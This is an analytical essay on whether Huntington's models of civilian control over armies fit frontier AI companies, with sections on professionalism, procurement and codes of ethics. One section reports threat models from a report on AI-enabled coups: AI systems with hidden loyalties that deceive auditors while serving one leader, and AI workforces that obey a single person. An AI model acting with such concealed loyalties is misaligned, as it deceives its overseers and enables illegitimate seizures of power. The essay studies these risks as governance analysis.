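# Objective and subjective civilian control as models for governing frontier AI companies

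## The two kinds of civilian control

Civilian control means that those who hold the means of force are subordinate to the lawful political authorities. In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), the American political scientist Samuel Huntington distinguished two ways of securing it. Under objective control, civilians give officers autonomy in professional matters, and in return officers obey them and stay politically neutral. Under subjective control, one civilian group (a ruler, a party, a class, a branch of government) binds the armed forces to itself. Much of the later study of civil-military relations starts from this distinction, and generations of American officers have learned a version of it in training.

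Huntington wrote about armies, but an army may no longer be the only body able to coerce a whole society. His distinction may therefore also help with governing frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general AI models. Rosa Brooks (2025), in *Understanding Current Threats to Democracy*, counts artificial intelligence among the sources of new threats to democratic institutions, and notes that such threats come from private organizations and powerful individuals as well as from states. A company's leaders might use its systems to seize power, and a government might use a company to seize or keep power. Huntington never applied his theory to companies, and whether it holds for them depends on what exactly he claimed about officers.

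### The problem

A body strong enough to protect a state is strong enough to overthrow it. This worry is at least as old as Plato's *Republic*. According to the summary in the Heritage Foundation's *American Perspectives on Civil-Military Relations and Democracy*, Socrates warns that the guardians who defend a city from attack are also a potential threat to it, and his remedy is to teach them the right ideas about their place. In *The Civil-military Problematique*, Feaver (1996) gives the modern version of the problem, which is that the military must be strong enough to do what civilians ask of it and subordinate enough to do only what they authorize. A government that wants both cannot simply keep its army small and badly armed, because that would make the army easier to control but less able to do what civilians ask.

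Civilian control is meant to do more than prevent coups. For Kohn (1997), it keeps security subordinate to the larger purposes of a nation. Military institutions developed around discipline and sacrifice in war. Even without a coup, an army could lead a society to run itself on those ideals and devalue everything else its citizens care about.

In *Civil-Military Relations*, an encyclopedia entry written after the book, Huntington held that force decides politics in a modern state only during constitutional crises and intense social conflict. The more common problem, he thought, is that political leaders depend on people who know more than they do. He therefore looked for parallels among diplomats, scientists and economists rather than in the Praetorian Guard, the Roman emperors' bodyguard. He wrote that people still fear generals more than economists because they remember past military interventions,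 associate officers with war, and see in an army a disciplined organization that few civilian bodies can match. Another reason he gave is that armies absorb a great deal of a society's wealth, by his figures about 40 percent of American gross national product during World War II and about 10 percent between 1947 and 1964.

### Objective control as a bargain

Huntington preferred to secure civilian control by making officers more professional. The Classics of Strategy review of his book describes this arrangement as a bargain.

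1. Civilian leaders decide whether to use force, when, and for what purpose. Policy and grand strategy stay in their hands.
2. They leave the planning and conduct of operations to officers and do not meddle in tactics.
3. Officers, free of interference, spend their careers mastering this work.
4. In exchange, officers keep out of politics.
5. When the government changes, they serve the new one as they served the old. In Huntington's words, they stand ready to serve "any civilian group which secures legitimate authority within the state".

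In *Civil-Military Relations*, Huntington restated his explanation of why officers accept civilian control. A professional officer guards his own sphere jealously but accepts a subordinate role outside it because he recognizes that he has no competence there. Where officers are not professionals, military and political roles blur, and so does the reason for soldiers to obey politicians.

Objective control requires officers to abstain from more than party politics. Risa Brooks (2020), in *Paradoxes of Professionalism*, points out that Huntington did not distinguish between kinds of political activity. He wanted the military "politically sterile and neutral", which she reads as ruling out party activity, public advocacy of military policies, and even thinking about how political factors might affect a strategy's chances of success. Advice then becomes a transaction in which civilians state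 their goals and officers return with military options, without either side working through the other's half of the problem.

She gives an example of an officer who had absorbed the lesson. During President Obama's 2009 review of strategy in Afghanistan, General Stanley McChrystal pressed for more troops. Ten years later he said that he might have avoided controversy by accepting fewer, but that the war as a whole was the civilians' responsibility and he, as a "technician", needed the troops to meet his operational objectives. The example also shows how hard it is to separate military from political decisions, since requesting that many troops was itself a political act with political effects.

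Huntington thought objective control could make an army as capable and as obedient as possible, without the usual trade-off between the two, because officers who concentrate on their craft fight better and officers who stay out of politics are less of a threat to the government. He believed subjective control could not achieve both, because it makes officers defer to civilians on military questions and so leads to failure on the battlefield.

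Huntington's main American example was the period after the Civil War. The country largely ignored its army, and he argued that this isolation produced the professional standards the United States relied on in its twentieth-century wars. The evidence for the isolation is poor. In a 1980 article summarized by Classics of Strategy, John Gates examined the army adjutant general's reports for 1867–97 and found that 17 to 44 percent of officers present for duty in army commands were serving in the Department of the East or its equivalent, the most settled part of the country. Many of the others lived in or near cities such as Chicago and San Francisco, and officers mixed freely with prominent civilians. American officers did become professionals in those decades, but apparently without being isolated from civilians.

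Officers owe obedience to whoever holds *legitimate* authority, so the bargain also requires that someone be able to say who that is. Huntington accepted this. He traced military intervention mainly to politics and called legitimate and effective political institutions the first requirement of civilian control. Professionalism requires a settled constitution and cannot create one. Samuel Finer, an early critic, went further and argued that professionals may intervene precisely because they see themselves as servants of the state and not of the government of the day.

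### What makes officers a profession

Huntington classed military officers as professionals, along with clergy, doctors and lawyers. He named the distinguishing marks of a profession as "expertise, responsibility, and corporateness" (quoted in NDU Press, 2017), so "professional" in this theory means more than competent or paid.

Expertise is a specialized skill that takes long study to acquire. For officers it is the "management of violence", a phrase Huntington took from the political scientist Harold Lasswell. It covers organizing, planning and directing an armed force, but not firing its weapons. Armies also employ engineers, pilots and doctors, but according to War on the Rocks, Huntington was looking for the skill that all or almost all officers share and that sets them apart from civilian professionals. He therefore excluded enlisted soldiers from the profession.

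Huntington used "responsibility" to mean that the expert performs a service on which society depends and owes it to society to perform it well. Kjetil Enstad summarizes this as a duty to exercise professional judgment on the state's behalf, without political interest of one's own. A sixteenth-century mercenary captain who raised a company of men and hired it out to a prince might have had the expertise, but he had no such duty.

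Corporateness is a shared sense of belonging to a distinct body that sets its own standards for entry and advancement, runs its own schools, and can tell members from outsiders.

States had to build professional officer corps deliberately. *Civil-Military Relations* dates the start of this process to a Prussian decree of August 6, 1808, which formally opened officer ranks to anyone with the required education, professional knowledge, valor and perception. Over the following century Prussia added educational requirements for entry, promotion by ability and achievement, a war academy and a general staff, which is a permanent body of officers who analyze and plan for war. Other European countries copied the system, many of them after Prussia defeated Denmark, Austria and France. In practice the change was incomplete, and a high proportion of European officers still came from the aristocracy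 at the end of the nineteenth century.

Each mark supports a different part of the bargain. Expertise gives civilians a reason to leave officers alone, and responsibility gives them some assurance about how officers will use that freedom. Corporateness matters because civilians can't rely on a duty that nobody enforces, and a body that controls entry and promotion can enforce it on its members. An occupation with expertise alone would have a claim to autonomy but little to offer in return.

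Huntington's confidence that professionalism would restrain officers partly reflected the time in which he wrote. According to Risa Brooks, sociologists in the 1950s saw professions as altruistic bodies that clients could trust, but by the 1970s they had become more skeptical.

### Subjective control

Subjective civilian control reduces the army's power by increasing that of civilians. Huntington objected that "civilians" are not a single group. Any society with a distinct military, he wrote in *Civil-Military Relations*, also has many civilian interests, and two of these may differ from each other far more than either differs from the army. People who call for civilian control usually mean control by themselves. In the 1957 book he compared the phrase to "states' rights", which he saw as a slogan that groups adopt when they are strong in the states and weak in Washington. Raising civilian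 power over the army therefore always means, in practice, raising the power of some civilians over others. Huntington described three ways of doing this.

Civilian control can mean control by a particular government institution. In seventeenth-century England, the Crown and Parliament each wanted civilian control of the army for itself. According to a historical entry printed alongside *Civil-Military Relations*, Parliament took over the army's funding and discipline after the Glorious Revolution of 1688–89, while the Crown kept command, so that neither could rule by force.

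Subjective control can also work through a social class. From the late seventeenth century until the French Revolution, European monarchs filled most officer posts with aristocrats and, except in the artillery and the engineers, disregarded training and talent. These officers had little reason to overturn a social order in which they already stood near the top, but choosing them this way meant that many were not much good at war.

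The remaining vehicle for subjective control is a constitutional form. Supporters of one type of regime claim that only their type puts civilians in charge, though civilians command armies in dictatorships as well as in democracies. Under this kind of control in the Soviet Union, the Communist Party ran its own organization throughout the armed forces. It also had a separate hierarchy of political commissars, party officials who watched over officers and their units and did not answer to the commanders they worked beside. At one time the secret police also had large armed forces of their own, so the army did not have a monopoly on violence. This control relied on officers being watched and outnumbered, and on their tie to the party, rather than on their professional restraint.

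The tie between the party and the army could loosen when the party was divided. After Stalin died in 1953, his successors fought over power and the army's political position grew stronger. Marshal Georgy Zhukov played a brief but important part in Soviet politics until Khrushchev had consolidated his power and removed him. Subjective control makes the army an asset of one civilian group, which gives every faction within that group a reason to seek the army's support.

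### What "subjective" means, and why law needs its own category

Writers have since used "subjective control" in several ways. Some popular summaries of Huntington's book equate it with legal and institutional limits on the army's autonomy. Small Wars Journal describes it as politicians' deep involvement in military affairs. Kasurak (2020), in *Huntington in Canada*, uses it to mean making the military in the image of society. He finds that it has triumphed in Canada, where political leaders have since 1963 paid little attention to the armed forces' case for a sphere and culture of their own. Research on how rulers protect themselves against coups concentrates instead on loyalty, politicization (making appointments, contracts or penalties depend on political allegiance) and penetration (placing the ruler's own agents inside an organization to watch or direct it).

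The label "civilian control" fits both Canada and Stalin's Soviet Union, even though the kind of control differs, so it is of little use to someone who has to judge what a government is doing.

Huntington judged a legal limit on the army by whose power it increased. Such a limit may or may not raise one civilian group above the rest, and the text of the law does not always show whether it will. In his 1956 article *Civilian Control and the Constitution*, he argued that the American Constitution had come to obstruct civilian control, although its framers had designed it to secure civil supremacy. His encyclopedia entry gives part of the reason. The Constitution divides authority over the military between president and Congress, so senior American officers have to be more political than British ones, who face a single unified leadership. American officers can seek support in Congress for projects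 they favor, and presidents can enlist them to promote projects of their own. Huntington objected to the way divided authority pulled officers into politics, rather than to legal limits as such.

Still, the popular summaries have some basis. The English settlement worked through law and was also subjective control in Huntington's sense. It was subjective because it gave Parliament power at the Crown's expense, and a royal decree that returned control of the army's money to the king would have been just as subjective.

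That scheme leaves out much of ordinary government. Suppose an inspectorate checks every organization of a certain type against the same published rules and penalizes violations, whoever the owners vote for. This is neither objective nor subjective control, because the inspectors neither rely on professional self-restraint nor ask for allegiance. It is better to treat it as a third kind of control, legal oversight, which works by inspection and penalty under general rules, whatever the political allegiance of those inspected. Huntington did not use this category, but it has some support in the literature. Larson (1974), in *Military professionalism and civil control*, observed that the steps the United States took after World War II to strengthen civilian control emphasized "external administrative and political arrangements", whereas Huntington relied on professionals' internal controls.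 Feaver later built a theory of civil-military relations around monitoring and punishment.

One test for the difference is whether the treatment would change if the people under control changed sides. The same legal power can pass or fail this test, depending on how it is used. An American president may lawfully dismiss senior officers, and one who removes a general for incompetence is acting on a standard that could apply to anyone. Rosa Brooks reports that in the first two months of his second term President Trump dismissed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and several other senior officers, and replaced them with people he deemed more loyal to his ideological agenda. If her account of his reasons is right, this was politicization by lawful means. She adds, without meaning to reassure, that civilians are, at the moment, "most assuredly controlling the military".

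Huntington might have disliked legal oversight too. Inspectors intrude on the professional sphere, and he thought civilian interference there undermined the professionalism that objective control depends on. Whoever writes the rules also belongs to some civilian group with its own interests, so legal oversight differs from subjective control only in degree. A rule drafted to catch only the government's critics is subjective control, even if it names no party.

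### Janowitz's alternative

The sociologist Morris Janowitz answered Huntington in *The Professional Soldier* (1960). He agreed that a democracy needs civilian control but disagreed about the separate spheres. As Rosa Brooks summarizes him, military decisions are inherently political, and the best way to keep them accountable is for civilians and officers to make them together. An army that grows culturally isolated may fail to achieve the nation's strategic goals, and its institutional needs may drift away from those of the society it serves.

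The two men therefore wanted different kinds of officer. Huntington's officer is politically neutral, set apart from society, and concerned with winning efficiently. In Larson's comparison, Janowitz's officer is politically sensitive, integrated with society, and concerned with using measured force to keep international relations workable. Both men trusted professionalism, but they disagreed about whether a professional conscience forms better at a distance from civilian life or within it.

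American soldiers had argued about this before either man wrote. Risa Brooks groups Huntington with General Emory Upton, who admired the Prussian model and wanted a standing professional force with authority over military operations. General John McAuley Palmer replied that a professional monopoly on military leadership broke with American tradition, and he preferred citizen-soldiers with close ties to society.

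Changes in warfare lent some support to Janowitz's side. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military Mission* lists several trends that were making armies more like civilian organizations. Weapons of mass destruction exposed civilians to the same dangers as soldiers. Large drafts brought civilian habits into the ranks. The growing importance of deterrence forced military leaders to consider political, social and economic policy. Huntington himself, citing Janowitz, conceded in *Civil-Military Relations* that the gap between military and civilian skills in advanced societies might be narrowing again. Gates's findings about where American officers actually lived also support Janowitz, since they suggest that high professional standards can develop among people in regular contact with civilians.

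None of this shows that integration makes officers obey. Officers who share their society's outlook will also share its political disputes, and Janowitz's politically sensitive professional has fewer reasons than Huntington's to stay out of them. Looking back after the Cold War, Feaver found neither model attractive. Travis (2017), in *Saving Samuel Huntington and the Need for Pragmatic Civil–Military Relations*, tried to combine them as "pragmatic civilian control", arguing that the right relationship between officers and politicians varies with the kind of war they are fighting.

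## How far an AI company resembles an army

Before applying Huntington's and Janowitz's models to an AI company, someone has to decide whom the state should control, which part of the state should do it, and what harm that control is meant to prevent. Huntington and Janowitz did not face the first question, because officers are identified by their commissions and uniforms. No published work seems to answer any of these questions in Huntington's terms, so the answers below extrapolate from his theory.

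### The case for the comparison

People who worried about democracy studied armies because armies held nearly all the means of large-scale coercion. Rosa Brooks argues that this was true when the framers wrote the American Constitution in 1787 but no longer is. Nineteen men with boxcutters carried out the September 11 attacks. In 2021 a ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline caused fuel shortages in much of the eastern United States.

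Her other examples include Elon Musk's control of Starlink, a satellite network that supplies the U.S. military with services ranging from internet access for sailors to Army command-and-control systems. Musk declined to provide the service in Crimea, which kept Ukrainian forces from using it in a planned attack. Vladimir Putin reportedly asked him not to extend it over Taiwan, as a favor to China.

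The other example is the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Musk led early in President Trump's second term. A small team of computer experts took control of payroll, personnel and data systems at almost every federal agency. Within weeks DOGE had placed thousands of employees on leave and frozen or canceled billions of dollars in spending, partly using AI tools to choose its targets. Many of the people and agencies that had resisted Trump in his first term complied without any use of armed force.

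These cases only partly support the comparison between an AI company and an army. Starlink gave Musk a veto, since he could withhold service, but that is much weaker than the power to make a government act. DOGE did compel people, but it used access and authority that the president had given it, so it is better evidence of what a government can do with a few technologists than of a company's power over a government.

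Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that more advanced AI could give companies the power they now lack. The report concerns systems that surpass top human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power, well beyond anything available when it appeared in April 2025. It describes three risk factors:

- **AI workforces loyal to leaders.** Even dictators depend on soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse illegal orders. Leaders could replace these people with AI systems that obey one person.
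- **Hidden loyalties.** A system could appear to serve the institution that uses it while serving someone else, and auditors might fail to notice.
- **Exclusive access.** A few executives or officials could keep for themselves capabilities that nobody else can match.

Openly or secretly loyal AI systems become most dangerous once governments and armies rely heavily on AI. Exclusive access could be dangerous even before then. These claims rest on argument and scenarios, with no past case to support them. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an August 2025 interview on the podcast AXRP, Davidson, who co-wrote the report, put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 percent and called the number "very made up".

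### Who the officers would be

A company's leaders are one possible counterpart to the officer corps. They decide what the company builds and whom it serves, much as generals direct an army. Under objective control, the state would leave technical decisions to them, and they would stay out of politics. Under subjective control, a president or party would make sure that allies ran the company.

The technical staff have a better claim to expertise, Huntington's first mark of a profession. If they are the officers, control depends on their willingness to refuse improper work, and they may have to refuse their own chief executive rather than a minister. The state would then have an interest in protecting their independence from their employer. Forethought expects companies to automate AI development and restrict access to their strongest systems. These changes would leave employees with less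 to withhold, which could weaken this check.

The AI systems themselves are the strangest candidate. Controlling them means specifying whose instructions they follow and testing whether they do. Companies already write documents that specify this. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) discusses the constitution Anthropic wrote for its model Claude. It tells Claude to refuse "actions that would help concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic requests them. But this constitution does not govern the models Anthropic deploys to the Department of Defense, where the question of who commands force arises most directly.

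A system trained to obey every lawful order, whoever holds office, would look like Huntington's ideal officer, and it would raise the same problem that somebody has to say which authority is legitimate. Forethought asks what a system should do in a constitutional crisis, when different authorities disagree about the law. Human officers would also disagree, which makes it hard for anyone to use the whole army for a doubtful purpose, but copies of one system would probably all reach the same answer. The law may not help much either. Davidson told AXRP that programming military robots to follow the president alone might be legal under current American law, although he thinks it would defeat the Constitution's intention.

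Company leaders are the most useful counterpart to military officers. They can answer for their decisions in a way that software can't, and they have authority over both the staff and the systems. A state would control very little if it approved a model's written rules but had no power over the people able to rewrite them.

### Army and company side by side

The table compares American officers with an American frontier AI company.

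| | Army officers | Frontier AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Oath | To support and defend the Constitution | None; leaders' legal duties run mainly to the company and its owners |
| Employer | The state | Private owners, who also depend on civilian and foreign customers |
| Ownership of the means of force | The state owns the weapons | The company owns its models and sells access to them |
| Disciplinary law | Military law, which makes disobeying a lawful order a crime | Ordinary civil, criminal and employment law |
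| Right to lobby | Narrow; officers on active duty may not campaign for a party | Broad; the company may lobby legislators and sue the government |
| Right to refuse work | Only unlawful orders | May decline contracts or set conditions, unless a law compels it |
| Number of rivals | Several services under one commander in chief | A few competing companies with separate owners |

Ownership matters most in comparing an AI company to an army. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, the Pentagon historically built critical technologies itself or tightly controlled their production. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) complains that it now buys access to AI while private companies keep control of training, testing and further development. Kris (2026), in *Non-State Entities and National Security*, describes a wider shift from selling equipment to leasing services. A military can keep using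 a tank it owns even if the manufacturer comes to oppose the war, but it may lose the use of a leased model. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) warns that a vendor's policies, updates or withdrawal of service can change what a military is able to decide. Armed forces also rely on digital infrastructure that private firms manage and sometimes dominate, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

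Companies have used their right to refuse. Kris cites Google, which decided in 2018 not to help the Pentagon with AI for Project Maven but later reversed that decision, and Microsoft, which blocked Israeli surveillance in Gaza. He attributes these refusals partly to the companies' customers. Traditional defense contractors earn their money mainly from the U.S. government and the foreign militaries it approves, so they have strong reasons to go along with the government. A company with a large civilian and foreign business depends less on that money and can refuse more easily.

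Critics see such refusals as a threat to civilian control. Wildeford, in *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic*, sets out their argument that Raytheon does not choose the Pentagon's targets, and that if every contractor could veto particular uses, a patchwork of private restrictions would limit what elected governments can do. The analogy with Raytheon is weaker for a leased service, because the supplier stays involved after the sale. Even so, a company that withdraws takes its weapons with it, whereas an officer who resigns on principle leaves the army's weapons behind.

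The number of rivals is less certain than the rest of the table. As of April 2025, Forethought counted only three developers (Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI) that had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science benchmark. It expected the field to narrow as costs rose. For now, competition between companies works a little like counterbalancing, in which a ruler keeps several armed forces so that none can seize power alone, although no ruler set up this competition.

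### Where the comparison breaks down

Coups have always depended on people's cooperation. Davidson explained on the AXRP podcast that a minority of an army can be enough because soldiers do not want to fight each other, so they tend to side with whoever they expect to win. But the plotters still need everyone else to stand aside, and they need society to keep working afterwards. He mentions a military government in Ghana that returned power after discontent spread. In mature democracies, even coup attempts are rare because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to do the same.

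Both of Huntington's forms of control make use of a leader's dependence on subordinates. Professional norms make subordinates unwilling to join a coup, and political commissars make them afraid to. If a company leader could replace subordinates with obedient AI systems, these methods could influence little besides the leader's own character and fears. The comparison with an army therefore fits a company that still needs its staff better than it fits the automated company that most worries Forethought.

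A company might not be able to get that far. Davidson pointed out on AXRP that the company would have to hide its systems' loyalties from employees and outside testers, perhaps for years. Modern armies also use many different systems, and military reviewers already look for signs of foreign sabotage. A head of state would not need the same secrecy, because he could openly claim that military AI should obey him.

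Private ownership makes objective control hard to apply to a company, even without automation. In Huntington's bargain, the state grants the military autonomy in return for political silence. A company already has autonomy under property and constitutional law, and can defend it in court. CEPA reports that Anthropic, in its dispute with the Pentagon over limits on the use of its models, argued that government pressure violated constitutional protections. The state could offer contracts in return for political silence, but that might conflict with the American doctrine of "unconstitutional conditions", which restricts the government's power to make benefits depend on giving up a right. Objective control of a company would therefore need a different bargain, and it is not obvious what the state would offer.

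An AI company may resemble some older private organizations more than it resembles a modern army. Kris mentions the British East India Company and the privateers of the American Revolution, shipowners whom governments licensed to attack enemy vessels. In both cases, a state authorized private owners to use force that it did not fully command.

Rosa Brooks doubts that the civil-military framework is still much help. She argues that if "the military" means only the uniformed services, it leaves out other people who can coerce a society, but if it means everyone who can use force on a large scale, "military" and "civilian" no longer have definite meanings. Calling an AI company an army would make the terms even less definite. Her objection applies less to the distinction between binding an organization to the law and binding it to a ruler, which does not depend on uniforms. But she is right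 that civilian control alone is a poor test of democratic health, since elected civilians were in charge throughout the DOGE episode.

### Competence against control

Competence–control theory is a rival framework that does not rely on a comparison with the army. It concerns any governor, such as a state, that relies on outside experts to carry out its aims. Capable experts are useful but hard to control, and controlling them tightly makes them less useful. *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation* (Johansen and Kruck, 2025) applies this theory to American policy on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention.

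One framework sorts policies by whether the state commands and punishes or cooperates and encourages, and by whether it builds capacities or writes rules for private firms. These two distinctions give four modes of control. Which one a state chooses should depend on how fast technology is changing and how intense the state's rivalry with other powers is.

| Mode | What the state does | Technological change | Geopolitical rivalry | Main U.S. period |
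|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative capacity-building | Pools its capacities with those of companies | Moderate | Moderate | 1990s |
| Soft regulation | Encourages voluntary guidelines without enforcing them | Strong | Moderate | 2000s to mid-2010s |
| Centralised capacity-building | Builds its own expertise so that it needs companies less | Moderate | Strong | Mid to late 2010s |
| Hard regulation | Relies on companies but binds them with rules, monitoring and sanctions | Strong | Strong | Early 2020s |

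Johansen and Kruck measure rivalry partly by military spending. The United States spent about thirteen times as much as China in the 1990s, seven times as much in 2010 and 3.7 times as much in 2015. They measure technological change partly by AI patents. The yearly number almost tripled between 2000 and 2010, stayed roughly level for much of the following period, and rose by 62.7 percent from 2021 to 2022.

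No mode lasted, because each led to dissatisfaction. Under soft regulation, the Army treated Boeing as something like a partner in Future Combat Systems, a program to network manned and unmanned vehicles. Officials struggled to oversee a contractor that had more skilled people than they did, and the Defense Department eventually canceled the program. When the Pentagon then tried to build up its own expertise, private firms were better at competing for talent.

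Party politics explains the pattern less well. Soft regulation began under George W. Bush and continued through Barack Obama's first term, while the centralised approach began under Obama and peaked under Donald Trump.

The evidence comes from one country and one kind of weapon, and some of the classifications are disputable. Describing the late 2010s as a time of moderate technological change depends heavily on patent counts and computing power. Someone who gave more weight to the 2017 introduction of the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, would have expected hard regulation several years earlier than Johansen and Kruck find it.

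The theory nevertheless explains why some governments court AI companies in one decade and coerce them in the next, which Huntington's theory does not. It attributes the change to a trade-off between capability and obedience. Huntington thought objective control could make an army as capable and as obedient as possible. Johansen and Kruck hold that a state cannot maximize both, and they are probably right about AI companies, whose capability comes from resources and customers that the state does not control. The theory also applies to organizations whose members have no oath or shared profession.

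The theory's weakness is that it treats the state as a single actor with a single interest. A binding rule for every developer counts as hard regulation, but so could a contract term aimed at a president's critics. Kris reports that the U.S. government has taken equity stakes and revenue shares in important firms, and has used its regulatory and enforcement powers to help allies and hurt opponents. Calling this strong state control leaves out which civilians gained from it, and Huntington's distinction between objective and subjective control is still more useful for showing that.

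### Two dangers that pull against each other

Company leaders might use their systems to take power from a lawful government. A government might use a company to exceed its lawful powers, or to stay in power after it should have left office. Kris already sees milder versions of both problems. Companies that limit national security policy do not answer to voters. A government that dominates those companies gains control over more than defense, because they often run the services that private life depends on. He proposes remedies for each problem, and some of them conflict.

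Companies place limits on military use of their products, but the Defense Department and the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, have adopted policies that require suppliers to permit "any lawful use". This removes a veto held by unelected people, but it also removes an obstacle to abuse wherever the law is permissive or out of date. Kris accepts that rejecting private limits may require stronger public ones. Protecting companies from retaliation has the opposite drawback. A right to sue over government coercion would help a company that refuses to spy on the president's opponents, but company leaders could also use it to delay an honest inspection.

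A single government project to develop frontier AI would put the work under public authority and reduce private executives' independent power. But it could also give a head of state, or the project's director, exclusive access to the strongest systems. Forethought therefore advises against centralization unless other risks make it necessary, while conceding that one project might improve security and reduce the pressure to race. In the AXRP interview, Davidson says he thinks existing checks on both companies and the executive branch are so poor that a carefully designed central project could be an improvement, though several regulated projects would be better still.

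Some measures reduce both dangers. Forethought recommends that companies disclose their systems' capabilities and uses to independent auditors, to several parts of the executive, and to legislators from all major parties. It also favors contracts that let either the company or the government block an especially dangerous deployment. These arrangements prevent any single executive or official from deciding alone, although a leader who invoked an emergency would have a strong argument for bypassing them.

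Buying from several suppliers looks like another measure of this kind, and both Kris and Forethought support it. It limits what any one company can withhold and how many systems one company's hidden loyalties would affect. Yet Davidson suspects that a few competing companies would be in a weak position if the executive demanded AI without safeguards. A company that refused could lose the contract to a rival that agreed.

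## Whether AI developers form a profession

Objective control needs a profession that disciplines its own members. AI developers only partly meet Huntington's three criteria for a profession: they have some of the required expertise, almost no enforceable responsibility to society, and only a few early signs of corporateness. The state most needs to control company leaders, but it also matters whether technical staff have professional standards, because future leaders could learn them there, as generals learn theirs by rising through the officer corps.

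### Expertise

Developers at rival AI companies share a skill that outsiders lack. John Schulman co-founded OpenAI, moved to Anthropic and later became chief scientist of Thinking Machines. He could move between them because all three train large neural networks in broadly similar ways. The skill also takes years to learn, so AI development passes the simplest version of Huntington's test.

AI development has no agreed course of training. An American doctor must graduate from medical school, pass national examinations and train under supervision in a hospital. No body sets comparable requirements for AI developers. Many have doctorates, but Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder who leads research on the inner workings of models, has no university degree. Companies also keep much of their most valuable knowledge secret from one another, while an army teaches its doctrine to all its officers.

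The larger gap concerns safety. A licensed engineer can calculate and certify the load a bridge will bear, but AI developers have no settled method for giving a comparable guarantee. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi quotes a Google DeepMind employee who says developers can test whether a system behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep behaving well when it matters. He also quotes Nate Soares of MIRI, a research institute that warns of human extinction from AI. Soares says experts disagree over whether AI has a 2–20 percent chance of destroying civilization or a chance above 90 percent, and that a bridge whose safety was disputed like this would close immediately. AI developers know much more about building their systems than about keeping control of them, and a state needs them to do both.

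Automation could weaken even the expertise AI developers have. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that by June 2026 Anthropic's models were writing the large majority of the code merged into the company's codebase. If AI systems start to design and train their successors, much of the scarce skill will lie in software, which a professional body cannot educate or expel.

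### Responsibility

An officer has one client, the state. A frontier AI company has obligations of some kind to its shareholders, its users, the governments that buy from it, and the public, which bears the risk of serious harm from its systems. These groups want different things. A user may want help with something that endangers the public, and shareholders may want the company to release a model before anyone knows whether it is safe.

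In practice, a developer's client is the employer. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance a stated public benefit against shareholders' financial interests. Both are incorporated in Delaware, where only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that balance. State attorneys general have some oversight of OpenAI through the nonprofit foundation that controls it, but members of the public cannot sue either company to enforce the balance.

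Older professions place the duty on individuals. In many American states, a licensed engineer whose client overrules her in a way that endangers life must notify the client and the appropriate authority, and the state board can punish her if she does not. Without such a duty, objections may never leave the company. Volkswagen installed software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during those tests. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) recounts that software engineers objected to management but did not take their concerns to the authorities.

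In a 2024 open letter, current and former staff of AI companies said that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns outside their companies (South China Morning Post, *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*). California has since given some developers legal protection if they report a danger, but no developer will lose their career for staying silent about one.

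### Corporateness

Corporateness is the mark that AI development most clearly lacks. The table compares it with three licensed professions in the United States.

| | Medicine | Law | Licensed engineering | AI development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls entry | State boards, through degrees, examinations and hospital training | State courts and bar examiners, usually through a law degree and examination | State boards, through degrees, examinations and supervised experience | Each employer |
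| Whom the practitioner serves | The patient | The client, with duties to the court | The client or employer, with public safety first | The employer |
| Who can expel | State medical board | State courts | State engineering board | Nobody |
| What expulsion means | Loss of the right to practice | Loss of the right to practice | Loss of the right to approve plans for the public | Does not exist; a developer whom one company fires may join another |

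The table simplifies engineering. Most states let engineers who design products for a manufacturer work without a license, and AI developers are in much the same position. The council that writes American engineering examinations introduced one for software engineers in 2013 and dropped it in 2019 because so few people took it.

Dismissal by an employer is a poor substitute for expulsion by professional peers. It removes someone from only one company, and an employer may dismiss someone for refusing to do improper work. Peers also have no say in who leads AI companies. Dario Amodei was an AI researcher before he ran Anthropic, while Sam Altman was a start-up investor before he ran OpenAI, and neither needed a professional body's approval.

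AI developers also lack jurisdiction, meaning a recognized claim to a particular kind of work. Anyone with enough money and computing power may train an AI model, whereas a private citizen may not raise an army. Beavis, writing for the Australian Army's research center, reports that the army's chief in 2024 based his account of the military profession on jurisdiction, expertise and self-regulation.

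### What codes of conduct do

Professional associations have often written codes of ethics to persuade the public that their members deserve to regulate themselves. Kremer explains in *Social, Ethical and Professional Issues* that these associations expected a code to work alongside an ethics board that could deter misconduct. Computing has codes of ethics, but there is very little deterrence behind them.

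The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computing researchers and practitioners, revised its code in 2018. Members must avoid harm, respect privacy and treat the public good as the primary consideration. ACM supports the code mainly through education, including case studies, an advice blog and work to add ethics to university courses. Its heaviest sanction is expulsion. Members of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) promise to hold public safety paramount and to disclose dangers promptly, and IEEE can censure, suspend or expel those who break its code. The two organizations also share a *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice*, under which engineers serve an employer's interests only where these are consistent with the public interest. The public is therefore clearly the ultimate client. But people can build AI systems without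 belonging to either organization, so expulsion is a weak sanction.

McNamara and colleagues tested whether the ACM code changes what developers decide. They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers and asked them to imagine joining a company as lead developer. They told about half of the participants, chosen at random, that the company built its culture on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. They told the control group only that the company had strong ethical standards. Everyone then considered 11 dilemmas, and for each chose between two actions or answered that they were unsure.

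The code made no statistically significant difference on any dilemma, for students or professionals. In a dilemma resembling the Volkswagen case, 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code were willing to build the test-evading software, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not.

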